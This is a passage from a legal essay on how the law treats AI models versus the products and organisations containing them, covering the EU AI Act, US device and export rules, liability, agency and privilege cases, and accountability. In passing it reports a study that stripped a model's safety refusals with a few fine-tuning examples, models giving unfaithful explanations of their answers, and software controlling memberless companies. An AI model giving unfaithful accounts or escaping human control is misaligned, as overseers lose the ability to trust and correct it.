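The model does inherit one property from the product, which is being on the EU market. The duties apply only once a provider has placed the model on that market, and under the Commission's guidelines, placing a product that contains the model there can count as doing so. Suppose an American developer supplies its model to an American integrator, who builds the referral product and sells it to a hospital in Lyon. The developer has sold nothing in Europe, but the Commission counts the model as on the EU market once the product is, and normally counts the developer as the model's provider. If the developer had clearly excluded distribution and use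 in the EU, the integrator would become the model's provider instead. The model is on the market because the product containing it is, which meets every condition for inheritance. The inherited property is modest, though, and the duties that follow are still those for models.

Under the Act, a model can also affect the legal category of the system that contains it. *Recital 100*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, counts a system that contains a general-purpose model as a "general-purpose AI system" if the model gives it the capability to serve a variety of purposes. A chatbot that answers questions on any subject would qualify. The referral product probably wouldn't, because it accepts only referrals and returns only rankings, even if its model could do much more.

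Which regulator supervises an AI system can even depend on what the system contains or what contains it. National authorities supervise most AI systems. Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive charge, with some exceptions, of two kinds of system: those built on a general-purpose model made by the same company or corporate group, and those embedded in a very large online platform or search engine. The second rule resembles the diplomatic convention's rule on embassy furniture, because the system comes under the platform's or search engine's regulator by being inside it. But this rule, too, applies to systems rather than models. The Commission already had exclusive charge of general-purpose models, wherever they were.

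### Who becomes the provider

Most high-risk duties fall on the system's provider. Under Article 25, a company can become the provider of a system someone else made if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk in a way that makes it high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) gives an example of a change of purpose. A company licenses a general-purpose chat system and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the chat system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prepared prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist. This makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, although it made no technical changes to the chat system.

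Schnurr finds other cases much less clear. A company might give all its staff a general-purpose assistant, which the personnel department uses to summarise CVs before ranking the candidates by hand. University teachers might use one to draft exam questions and model answers, then grade the exams themselves. A low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Microsoft, which sells such an assistant, but the difficulty is real regardless. AI agents make the problem worse. If an agent with access to a company's records starts comparing job candidates without anyone having deployed it for that, nobody has changed its intended purpose, and Article 25 gives little guidance on who is responsible.

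When a new provider takes over, the original one is no longer the provider of that specific system, but it may still have obligations. The Omnibus requires the original provider to share documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give technical access for testing. Suppliers of models and other components must also agree in writing with the provider of a high-risk system on what information and help they will supply. Free and open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. The Legal 500 puts the maximum fine for breaking these rules at €15 million or 3% of turnover.

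So the referral product's category does have consequences for the model developer. It has to help the integrator comply, because its model is inside a high-risk system. It would owe no such help to a customer who used the same model to write product descriptions. The developer has acquired a duty from the product, while the model's own category has stayed where it was. (Whether the developer must also pay for harm, and whether software is a "product" for that purpose, are questions of liability law.)

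An integrator who trains a general-purpose model further can also become the provider of the modified model, but the Commission considers this to happen only if the training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the extra training must use more than a third of the computation used to train the original model. An integrator who can't find out or estimate the original amount compares the extra training with a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ operations if the original model has systemic risk and 10²³ if it doesn't.

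The one-third line is very high. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and the developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A third of that is 2.1 × 10²⁴. If the integrator fine-tuned the model on 10 million tokens of old referrals, the same rule gives 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, or 1/500,000 of that threshold. The developer would therefore still be the provider of the hospital's model under the Act, even though it would now be a different model from the other customer's by Sun and colleagues' test of what belongs to a model.

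The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the one-third computation threshold and describes it as mainly forward-looking. Using a ratio makes sense because training a larger model on the same extra data takes more computation. But computation is a weak proxy for a change in risk. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues greatly weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo's tendency to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples. Such a change would fall far below the threshold, so a regulator would have to rely on the vaguer standard of significant change.

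### General-purpose systems and the draft guidelines

A law that classifies systems by purpose is hard to apply to one sold for every purpose. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, says organisations ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk, since people could use them for almost anything in Annex III. It starts from the view that the user decides what such a tool is for, and so may take on the provider's duties under Article 25.

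The Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 put more of the burden on the original provider. According to Jones Day's summary, a general-purpose system is high-risk if high-risk uses are reasonably foreseeable from its capabilities and the provider has not expressly and consistently excluded them. Simon and colleagues point out that a system can still be high-risk if its advertising or technical documents suggest a purpose that the contract forbids.

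Two providers could sell identical systems built on identical models, and only one system would be high-risk if only its provider advertised it to hospitals for triage. This difference makes more sense if the category is meant to hold companies to what they tell customers than if it is meant to describe how dangerous the software is, because a provider that advertises a system for triage invites hospitals to rely on it for that purpose.

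Providers will have a strong incentive to exclude high-risk uses. Under the Omnibus, a provider who clearly specifies that others must not turn its system into a high-risk one also does not have to give documentation to a new provider who does it anyway. A hospital that ignores the exclusion then has all the duties of a provider but less of the information it needs to meet them. The requirement for written agreements with suppliers may provide some of that information, but only if the supplier is willing to sign one.

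Under the draft, regulators are also to assess several AI systems together as one "complex" system if they jointly influence a high-risk decision. Schnurr describes a hospital where one vendor's system scores patients' surgical risk. Two other systems use that score, one to advise on anaesthesia and one to set thresholds for ward alarms, and a fourth uses the alarm system's predictions to help allocate beds. A small system in such a chain could be part of a high-risk system even if it would not be high-risk when assessed alone. This is closer to redrawing the boundary of the whole system than to passing a category down to one part, though the effect on that part's supplier may be similar.

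The draft guidelines are not binding. The consultation closed in the summer of 2026, and the Commission had not adopted a final version as of 20 November, according to a Legal 500 note of that date.

### Classifying the two copies

On these rules, the two copies of the hospital example's model come out as follows.

| | Copy in the referral product | Copy behind the bare interface |
|---|---|---|
| Category of the model | General-purpose model | General-purpose model |
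| Provider of the model | Model developer | Model developer |
| Category of the system around it | High-risk through Annex III, and probably also as a medical device | Not high-risk, provided the developer consistently excludes high-risk uses |
| Provider of that system | Integrator | Model developer, if the interface makes it a system at all |

The model entries are identical because they depend on the model's abilities and supplier, but the system entries differ because someone has given one copy a medical purpose.

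The entries in the right-hand column can change depending on what the customer does. If the customer with the bare interface writes a short script to rank emergency referrals and starts using it in a clinic, that customer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, possibly without the model developer knowing. Article 25 makes the customer the provider if the interface was already a system; otherwise, the customer is the provider because it has built its own system and put it into service.

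The output filter can matter elsewhere in the Act, though it plays no part in the table. From 2 December 2026, the European Union prohibits certain systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A provider may not sell a system that is intended to generate such material, or one that foreseeably and reproducibly generates it and lacks reasonable safeguards against doing so. Two image generators could therefore contain the same model, and only the one without reasonable safeguards would be illegal. The possible safeguards listed in the preamble include changes to the model, such as training it to refuse, and additions around it, such as content filters. If a product is lawful because of its filters, another product that uses the same model without them may be illegal.

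### American rules that include the parts

Two American rules extend a product's legal category to its parts. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, "including any component, part, or accessory". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts software as a component if it is meant to be part of the finished device.

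If the referral product is a device in American law, the hospital's copy of the model is one too, because it is a component of that product. The copy behind the bare interface is not a device, even though the two copies are identical. This is a clear case of a model inheriting its legal category from the product, which the EU Act avoids. It has little effect on the model developer, though, because the FDA's quality rules have long exempted companies that make only components, and such companies generally don't have to register with the agency either. The agency deals mainly with whoever makes the finished device.

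Congress has also limited how far device status spreads within a product. In 2016 it excluded several kinds of software function from the definition of a device, including some that advise clinicians who can independently review the basis for the advice. The maker of the referral product might claim this exclusion, though a ranking from a large language model is hard to review in that way. If a product combines an excluded function with a device function, the FDA may not regulate the excluded function as a device, but it may assess how that function affects the safety and effectiveness of the device function. This seems sensible, because a billing feature does not become medical when it is combined with a diagnostic one, but it could still crash the program they share.

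The other rule comes from export control. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the export of listed goods and often extend the restriction to parts "specially designed" for them. Section 772.1 defines that term in two stages, which officials call "catch and release". Paragraph (a) catches, among other things, any part, component or software for use in or with a listed item. Read alone, it would catch every screw in a military aircraft. Paragraph (b) then releases many of these parts, including screws, washers, springs and similar items of any shape. It also releases a part that does the same job, in an equivalent form, as one already in production for an uncontrolled product, and anything developed as a general-purpose item, without knowledge that it was for a particular product or type of product.

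A navigation program that a company writes for a controlled drone would probably count as "specially designed." A general-purpose language model that an engineer later installs in the same drone probably would not, because the model's developer had no particular drone or type of drone in mind. It is uncertain whether the definition of "specially designed" covers model weights, because it applies to commodities and software, and the Commerce Department classed the weights of the most advanced models as "technology" in a January 2025 rule. Four months later, the department announced that it would rescind the rule.

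The two American rules also treat an uninstalled part differently. Export rules control a spare part specially designed for a controlled aircraft even if nobody ever installs it. Control depends on the product the designer had in mind, and a company claiming the general-purpose release needs documents from the time of development to support it. Under device law, a model is a device component only because someone intends to put it in a device, and the developer's other customers can use exact copies without acquiring a device. A general-purpose model is therefore a poor candidate for inheriting a category under export rules and a fairly good one under device law, where the integrator's intention can be enough.

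### Where the remedy falls

An AI system's legal category does not determine what changes an authority will order when something goes wrong. For example, on 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. The authority's complaints included the lack of a legal basis for collecting personal data to train the models, inaccurate answers about people, and the lack of an age check. OpenAI blocked Italian users. In April the authority set conditions for lifting the order, including a privacy notice, an age gate, and ways for people to object to the use of their data and to have false statements corrected or erased. ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April.

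Despite the complaint about training data, none of the conditions required OpenAI to retrain or delete a model. The order also did not mention Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had announced two weeks earlier was running on OpenAI's GPT-4. This is understandable, since a data protection authority acts against a company's processing of data and cannot act against the model weights themselves. But it meant Italians could infer very little from the restriction on one product about the legal position of the same model in another.

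The Clearview settlement restricted access to the company's face database but not to its recognition algorithm. Clearview AI had collected billions of photographs from the internet, turned the faces into numerical faceprints and let customers search them. The American Civil Liberties Union sued under an Illinois law on biometric data. In the settlement of May 2022, Clearview agreed not to offer the database to most private companies anywhere in the United States and, for five years, not to offer it to anyone in Illinois, including the police. It could still sell the algorithm on its own. The algorithm alone can compare two photographs that a customer already has, but identifying a stranger, the use the plaintiffs most feared, requires the database.

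Regulators can act against the model itself. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Everalbum, a photo storage company, of misleading users about facial recognition and about deleting their pictures. Its order required the company to delete the facial recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos, along with some of the photos. Such an order affects every product that depends on the model. If a regulator withdrew the hospital's referral product, the customer with the bare interface would be unaffected, but if it ordered the developer to delete the weights, both customers would lose their model.

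## Whether a model shares its organisation's legal personality, authority and privileges

The hospital that uses the referral product is a legal person. It can authorise people to act for it, so an authorised manager who orders a scanner commits the hospital to paying for it. It can usually keep its discussions with its lawyers secret from an opponent in court.

A hospital manager gets her authority from the hospital, and what she tells its lawyers about her work is often privileged. But the hospital doesn't give legal personality to her, because she was already a person, or to its ambulances, because they are property. A model could resemble the manager in one of these respects and the ambulances in another.

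### Legal personality

A company becomes a legal person through registration, and that status doesn't spread to its parts. A subsidiary is a legal person only because someone registered it too, while a department isn't one, however large it grows. A model inside a company would therefore need a rule of its own to become a person, and neither English nor American law has one. (Whether a group can be *morally* responsible is a separate question.)

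In the best-known case on the subject, Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022 after a grandmother's death, as Law360 Canada's *Court rejects Air Canada's 'remarkable' denial of liability* recounts. A chatbot on the airline's website wrongly suggested that customers could apply for the bereavement fare retroactively. Moffatt claimed $880 before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal ordered the airline to pay a total of $812.02, according to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot, Not Me*.

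Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) quotes the tribunal's statement that Air Canada was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It said the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told people.

The airline may not have meant to claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. The law firm Lenczner Slaght (2024) points out that the airline's stated defence was that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal read that defence as a claim of separate legal status, apparently without evidence about how the chatbot worked or who had designed it. The defence would have been weak even if the chatbot had been a person, since companies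 are ordinarily liable for what their staff tell customers in the course of their work.

*Moffatt* carries little weight as a precedent because decisions of a small-claims tribunal don't bind the courts, but its reasoning is still useful here. The tribunal held the airline responsible for the chatbot's statements because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It did not treat the chatbot as having any of the airline's legal properties.

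In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a more general statement on liability for AI harms in England and Wales. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, one of the country's most senior judges, chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement isn't binding, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) notes, but it is probably a good indication of what English courts would decide.

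The taskforce concluded that AI has no legal personality and so can't owe duties or be liable. It also concluded, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system as such. Vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong, most often an employee's, and software isn't a legal person. An employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly.

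This can leave an injured patient worse off. If a triage nurse carelessly puts a patient with a heart attack at the bottom of the list, the hospital has to compensate the patient even if it recruited, trained and supervised the nurse properly. If the referral product makes the same mistake, the patient has to find a person who was careless, such as the clinician who signed off the ranking or the manager who bought the product without testing it. If everyone took reasonable care, the patient may get nothing.

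A non-delegable duty might close part of this gap. It makes an organisation responsible for a task being done carefully, whoever does it, and English hospitals probably owe their patients such duties. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports that the taskforce expanded its discussion of these duties in the final statement. But a non-delegable duty is normally still a duty of *care*, so the patient would have to persuade a court to judge the software's ranking as though a person had made it.

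California has addressed the opposite problem, a defendant who tries to blame the software. Since January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI cannot argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule, enacted by AB 316, is section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* reproduces. Defendants can sometimes escape liability by showing that another person's independent act intervened between their conduct and the injury, and the barred argument treats the AI as that other person.

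The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and it may be narrower than it looks, because defendants can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. If the referral product were in use in California, the hospital couldn't argue that the model acted on its own, but it could make much the same point by arguing that nobody could have foreseen such a bizarre ranking. It could also blame "any other person or entity", such as the integrator. The model is presumably not a person or an entity, so a jury couldn't assign it a share of the fault.

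AB 316 covers harm from a bare model as well as from a finished product. Its definition of "artificial intelligence", as reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is nearly the same as the definition of "artificial intelligence model" in California's law on large developers.

A legislature could still make software a legal person. Legislatures have given legal personality to companies and, in New Zealand, to a river. Some American states have decided against doing so for AI. A 2024 Utah law, for example, forbids state bodies from granting AI legal personhood or recognising it.

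### A company with no human members

A ban like Utah's might not matter much if the law professor Shawn Bayern is right. In "Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC" (2014) and a longer article the next year, he argued that American company law already allows software to have most of the practical powers of a legal person.

His argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners are called members, and they can write most of its internal rules themselves in a contract called the operating agreement. The procedure has four steps:

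1. A founder sets up an LLC with herself as the only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement that requires the company to act as a particular program decides.
3. She transfers the program to the company, along with any money or equipment it needs.
4. She resigns, leaving a company with no members and an operating agreement that still ties its actions to the program.

The company can own property, make contracts and sue, and the program's output determines when it does so. No human has the right to overrule the program.

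Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 consecutive days with no members. Bayern argues that the founder can exclude this rule in step 2, because the statute lists the provisions that an operating agreement can't override and this isn't one of them. If a court disagreed, she could instead set up two LLCs and make each the only member of the other, so that neither would ever lack a member.

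Matthew Scherer rejects this reading in "Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues" (2018). He doubts that courts would let a founder use rules about winding up a memberless company to keep one going forever, since no legislature adopted them for that purpose. The statute's wording also somewhat supports his view, because it defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the company's members, including a sole member, and it is hard to see whose agreement it would be after the last member left.

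In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), Lynn LoPucki accepts Bayern's conclusion and finds it alarming. He argues that algorithms could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries, not just American LLCs. Governments would struggle to stop this, because they often don't know who controls the companies they register, and companies can avoid one jurisdiction's rules by moving to another. He expects such companies to do best in crime and terrorism, where having no human controller to punish helps most.

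Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act, which took effect in 2024 and required most small companies to report who owned or controlled them. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, which restored much of the ignorance about who controls companies that LoPucki had described.

Scherer seems to be right about what a court would decide. But a court examines a company's structure only if someone brings a case, and until then LoPucki's point about ignorance may matter more. A founder could also skip step 4, remain a member and do what the program recommends. She would have given up less control than Bayern's argument requires, because she could stop following the program and a court could order her to stop.

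Even if all four steps work, the program doesn't become a legal person. The company is the legal person, and step 3 makes the program its property. If the company sold the program, the buyer would get none of the company's contracts or bank balances. If someone replaced the program under the terms of the operating agreement, the company would keep its rights and debts. Similarly, a company's sole director can control everything it does without owning its property or owing its debts. The program does get control of a legal person, which may be all that matters to someone worried about what it could do with that control.

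### Authority to act for the organisation

An "AI agent" is a program, but in law an agent is a person who has agreed to act for another person (the principal) and under that person's control. Within limits, an agent can change the principal's legal position, for example by making a contract.

American law doesn't treat programs as agents in this sense. Courts often follow the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the case law, which requires principal and agent both to be persons and to consent. It describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If the hospital's purchasing software orders bandages, the hospital has placed the order, just as if a manager had filled in the form. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999), which nearly every state has adopted, programs can form a contract even if no human reviews it. The Act calls such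 programs "electronic agents", but its official commentary explains that they are tools.

The UK taskforce's work offers no English equivalent on this point because contract formation was outside the scope of its draft, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*.

The difference between an agent and an instrument affects who bears the cost of a mistake. Suppose a hospital's purchasing clerk may spend up to $5,000 and orders a scanner for $50,000. The hospital can refuse to pay if the seller had no good reason to think she had authority to buy it, and the seller may then have a claim against the clerk. If a model orders the scanner, the hospital can't easily argue that its instrument lacked authority. It would probably have to show that the seller knew or should have known the order was a mistake, and nobody can bring a claim against the model. So an organisation may be more exposed to liability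 when a model makes its contracts than when an employee does, although under English law it may be less exposed when a model injures someone.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California considered whether the agent might be the company that supplied the software. According to Financial Express' *'Job application rejected at 1:30 AM'*, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring platform, and every application failed. One rejection arrived at about 1:30 on a weekend morning, which made him suspect that no human had read his application. In 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers. Workday replied that it only provided software and made no hiring decisions.

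Federal discrimination laws apply to employers and define an employer to include its agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the employers had delegated to it part of their traditional job of deciding which applicants to reject. She rejected his alternative theory that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed his claim of intentional discrimination.

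Judge Lin distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that mechanically applies criteria the employer has set. A company that sells spreadsheets doesn't become an employer's agent when a recruiter uses one to sort applicants. So what the software does matters only to whether its *vendor* is an agent. The vendor is a corporation, which can consent, owe duties and pay damages.

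On similar reasoning, the integrator of the referral product might be the hospital's agent, because it designed the ranking that does part of the hospital's work. The developer of the general-purpose model is much less likely to be the hospital's agent, because it supplied a model that could do many tasks, such as ranking referrals or translating menus, and the hospital never asked the developer to do either.

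The *Mobley* case is still at an early stage. On 22 June 2026 Judge Lin largely refused to dismiss the amended complaint (Black Enterprise, *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit*, 2026) and let claims under California's employment law proceed even for jobs outside the state. Workday told ITPro (*'The claims in the suit are false'*) that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Judge Lin did not decide in the June order whether this is true or whether the software discriminates.

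### Permission to use someone else's website

*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns a different kind of authority, a customer's permission to use an online account. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in AI agent, the Assistant, that can shop for its user. According to the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating Amazon's site.

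Amazon told Perplexity to stop sending its Assistant into customers' accounts, then sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. The customers had given the Assistant permission, but on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney decided that Amazon's refusal prevailed and ordered Perplexity to keep its agents off the site. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that she relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, in which a company broke the same federal law by continuing to enter Facebook with its users' permission after Facebook had told it to stop.

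The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order on 4 August 2026. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", no matter how sophisticated it has become (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The hacking law applies to "whoever" gains access to a computer without authorisation. Using a list from the federal firearms statute, the court read that word as covering people and organisations. It concluded that users, not Perplexity, were accessing Amazon through their own computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an AI agent.

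On the court's account, the customer is the only one using the site, so her permission doesn't have to extend to her AI agent. The result in this case may be the same as if it did, but access now depends on the customer's own permission. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service with users. If those terms forbid AI agents, a customer who uses the Assistant breaks them herself, even if the Assistant is only a tool.

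Calling the Assistant a tool also doesn't settle whose tool it is. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, argued that the judges had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The objection has some force, since Perplexity's servers send the instructions for moving around the site. Eric Goldman, a law professor commenting on McCarthy's article, reads the opinion as leaving an "invisible line" that a provider crosses when it does enough for its users to become the one acting.

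*Mobley* suggests that such a line might depend on how much of a decision the customer hands over, because handing over more makes it easier to see the vendor as taking part. Comet's users tell the Assistant what to find on Amazon, whereas employers allegedly left Workday's software to decide which applicants to reject. But the two courts were interpreting different statutes, and the Ninth Circuit limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" on the facts before it. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, such as injury claims.

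On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, FindLaw reported. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August decision concerned only the temporary order and sent the case back to the lower court.

### Legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege allows a client to keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of court if their purpose was to get legal advice. A company can be the client, and the privilege often covers what its employees tell its lawyers. A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for litigation. (Companies have free-speech rights too, and *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a liability suit, raised the question of whether they cover a model's output.)

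The case of Bradley Heppner, an executive accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, tested both protections. In 2025, after learning he was the target of an investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports on how he might defend himself. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could read them.

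In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) gives three reasons for denying attorney-client privilege to Heppner's exchanges with Claude. First, Claude is not an attorney. Second, the exchanges weren't confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and to disclose them to others, including government authorities. Third, Heppner wasn't seeking legal advice in the required sense, since his lawyers hadn't asked him to use Claude and Claude disclaims giving such advice. Rakoff thought the third reason was a closer call. The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time.

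Heppner had later given the documents to his lawyers, but Rakoff held that unprivileged documents don't become privileged when a client shares them with counsel.

Rakoff did suggest that Claude might have come within the privilege if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use it, because it then "might arguably be said to have functioned" like a skilled professional acting as the lawyers' agent. He was drawing on *United States v. Kovel* (1961), which extended the privilege to an accountant who helped a lawyer understand a client's affairs. Rakoff didn't decide the point, and his word "agent" fits awkwardly with the usual view that programs are instruments. Even if he is right, the client, not the model, would hold the privilege and decide whether to waive it.

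Rakoff's treatment of Claude is not entirely consistent. He says no privileged relationship can exist with it because privileges require a trusting *human* relationship, but he also calls it a "third-party" with whom Heppner shared his notes. Anthropic is a better candidate for the third party, since it could keep the text and hand it over. If Heppner had run a freely downloadable model on his own laptop, the confidentiality argument would have failed because no outside company would have received anything, though the model still wouldn't have been a lawyer.

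Confidentiality therefore depends on where the model runs and on what terms. Mondaq's *Federal Court Holds AI Communications Are Not Protected By Privilege* notes that services designed for lawyers often restrict disclosure and promise not to train on clients' data, and expects courts to treat their confidentiality differently. Venable's *AI, Privilege, and the Heppner Ruling* (2026) rejects the claim that using AI for legal matters automatically waives privilege. A consumer chatbot and a law firm's private service could use the same weights, and only the exchanges with the private service might be confidential.

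Also in February 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan reached a different result on work product in *Warner v. Gilbarco*. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* pairs the two rulings. Warner was representing herself in an employment dispute, and the company she was suing wanted to see how she had used ChatGPT. The judge refused to order her to hand over the material. In civil cases, the work product rule covers what a party prepares for herself as well as what her lawyer prepares. She normally loses that protection only by disclosing the material to her opponent or making it likely that the opponent will get it, and typing it into ChatGPT did neither.

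Some of the difference comes from the circumstances. Heppner was a criminal defendant whose lawyers hadn't asked for the reports, whereas Warner had no lawyer. But the judges also disagreed about what a chatbot is for this purpose. The judge in *Warner* treated it as a tool, so using it was more like writing notes than showing them to somebody. Neither ruling binds other courts, and a later judge could follow either.

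Suppose a patient sues the hospital over a referral that the product ranked too low. The hospital's lawyer tells a manager to use the integrator's model to summarise the records for the defence, under a contract that keeps the data confidential. The hospital would have a reasonable claim that those exchanges are protected. A nurse who asks a public chatbot whether she is to blame would have a much weaker claim, even if the chatbot runs on the same model.

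## Accountability: whether a model can answer for what its organisation does

A patient who sues the hospital over a low ranking wants compensation. She may also want accountability, meaning that someone explains how the ranking happened, answers questions about it and faces consequences if the answers are poor. The hospital can owe accountability to her, an inspector or a parliament even when it owes no money.

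### Answering to a forum

People use "responsible" for several things that are easy to confuse with accountability. Lauwaert and Oimann's *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a scientist who drops a glass tube of poison and kills her colleagues. If a fly in her eye made her stumble, she is causally responsible for the deaths, but nobody should blame her. If she dropped the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means others would be right to blame or punish her. Liability, by contrast, is a legal duty to pay or bear a penalty. An insurer may be liable for a car crash without having caused it or done anything wrong.

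Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court, auditor or professional tribunal. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The consequences range from a fine to a ruined reputation, and someone other than the forum may impose them. An ombudsman, for example, often can't punish anyone but can give parliament a reason to act.

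This definition excludes transparency and control, which are often mistaken for accountability in discussions of AI. A company can publish a lot of information about a model without any particular body having to examine it. An integrator controls a model by rewriting its system prompt, but that doesn't make the model explain anything to anyone.

Someone can also be accountable without being to blame. In many countries, a minister has to answer to parliament for a mistake by a junior official she has never met. She has to explain what happened even if she did nothing wrong.

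### From the organisation to the model

Suppose the referral product puts a patient with a heart attack at the bottom of the list, the clinician signs the ranking off, and an inspector asks the hospital to account for the delay. Someone might argue that the model is accountable too:

1. The hospital is accountable for the delay.
2. The model produced the delay as part of the hospital.
3. Accountability for an outcome passes to the part of the organisation that produced it.
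4. Therefore the model is accountable for the delay.

The clinician's signature makes the second premise debatable, but the argument mostly depends on the third. As it stands, the third premise is false, because it would also make a faulty ventilator accountable for a death. A nurse seems a better example, since she may have to answer to her professional body after a patient dies. But she answers for her own conduct under her profession's standards, so the hospital's accountability hasn't passed to her.

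Under what Bovens calls collective accountability, a forum can hold any member of an organisation to account for everything the organisation did, on the basis of membership alone. He doubts that this is morally acceptable. After the frauds at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, collective accountability would have treated a statistician who only processed data the same as a director who ordered secret accounts. He thinks it suits only special cases, such as small cabinets.

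The third premise is narrower than this, since it assigns accountability only to the part that produced the outcome. It is closer to the strategy Bovens prefers on moral grounds, which judges each official by what he or she contributed. But his strategy assumes that every contributor is someone who can give an account. To exclude the ventilator, the premise would have to be limited to parts that can answer for the outcome they produced.

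### Whether a model can answer

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) proposes three conditions for an agent to be fit to be held responsible. The agent must be able to judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to those judgements, have reasonable access to the information it needs to assess those choices, and have control over what it chooses. Lauwaert and Oimann add that other people's reactions must be able to affect the agent. So an accountable model would have to understand what it did, respond to reasons, and be able to bear consequences.

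**Understanding.** A current language model can explain what triage is for and why delay is dangerous in a heart attack. It may know much less about the case in front of it, because the referral product shows it a letter and not the patient. Its account of a past ranking may also be wrong. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions whose correct answer was always "(A)". The models became more likely to answer "(A)" to new questions, but almost never mentioned the pattern in their explanations. This is a reason to check a model's account against other evidence. Newer models may do better, and people misdescribe their own reasons too, so the study doesn't show that a model can never give an accurate account.

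List borrows the word "conversable" from the philosopher Philip Pettit for an agent whom others can challenge with reasons and who can offer reasons back. A language model seems to qualify, at least on the surface. If an inspector pointed out that heart attacks in diabetic patients can cause little pain, it would probably agree and revise the ranking. But models also tend to accept bad objections, and the correction usually lasts only as long as the conversation. A nurse who accepts the same criticism can apply it to later patients, but the model will treat the next diabetic patient as it treated the last one unless someone changes the prompt, retrains the model or gives it a memory.

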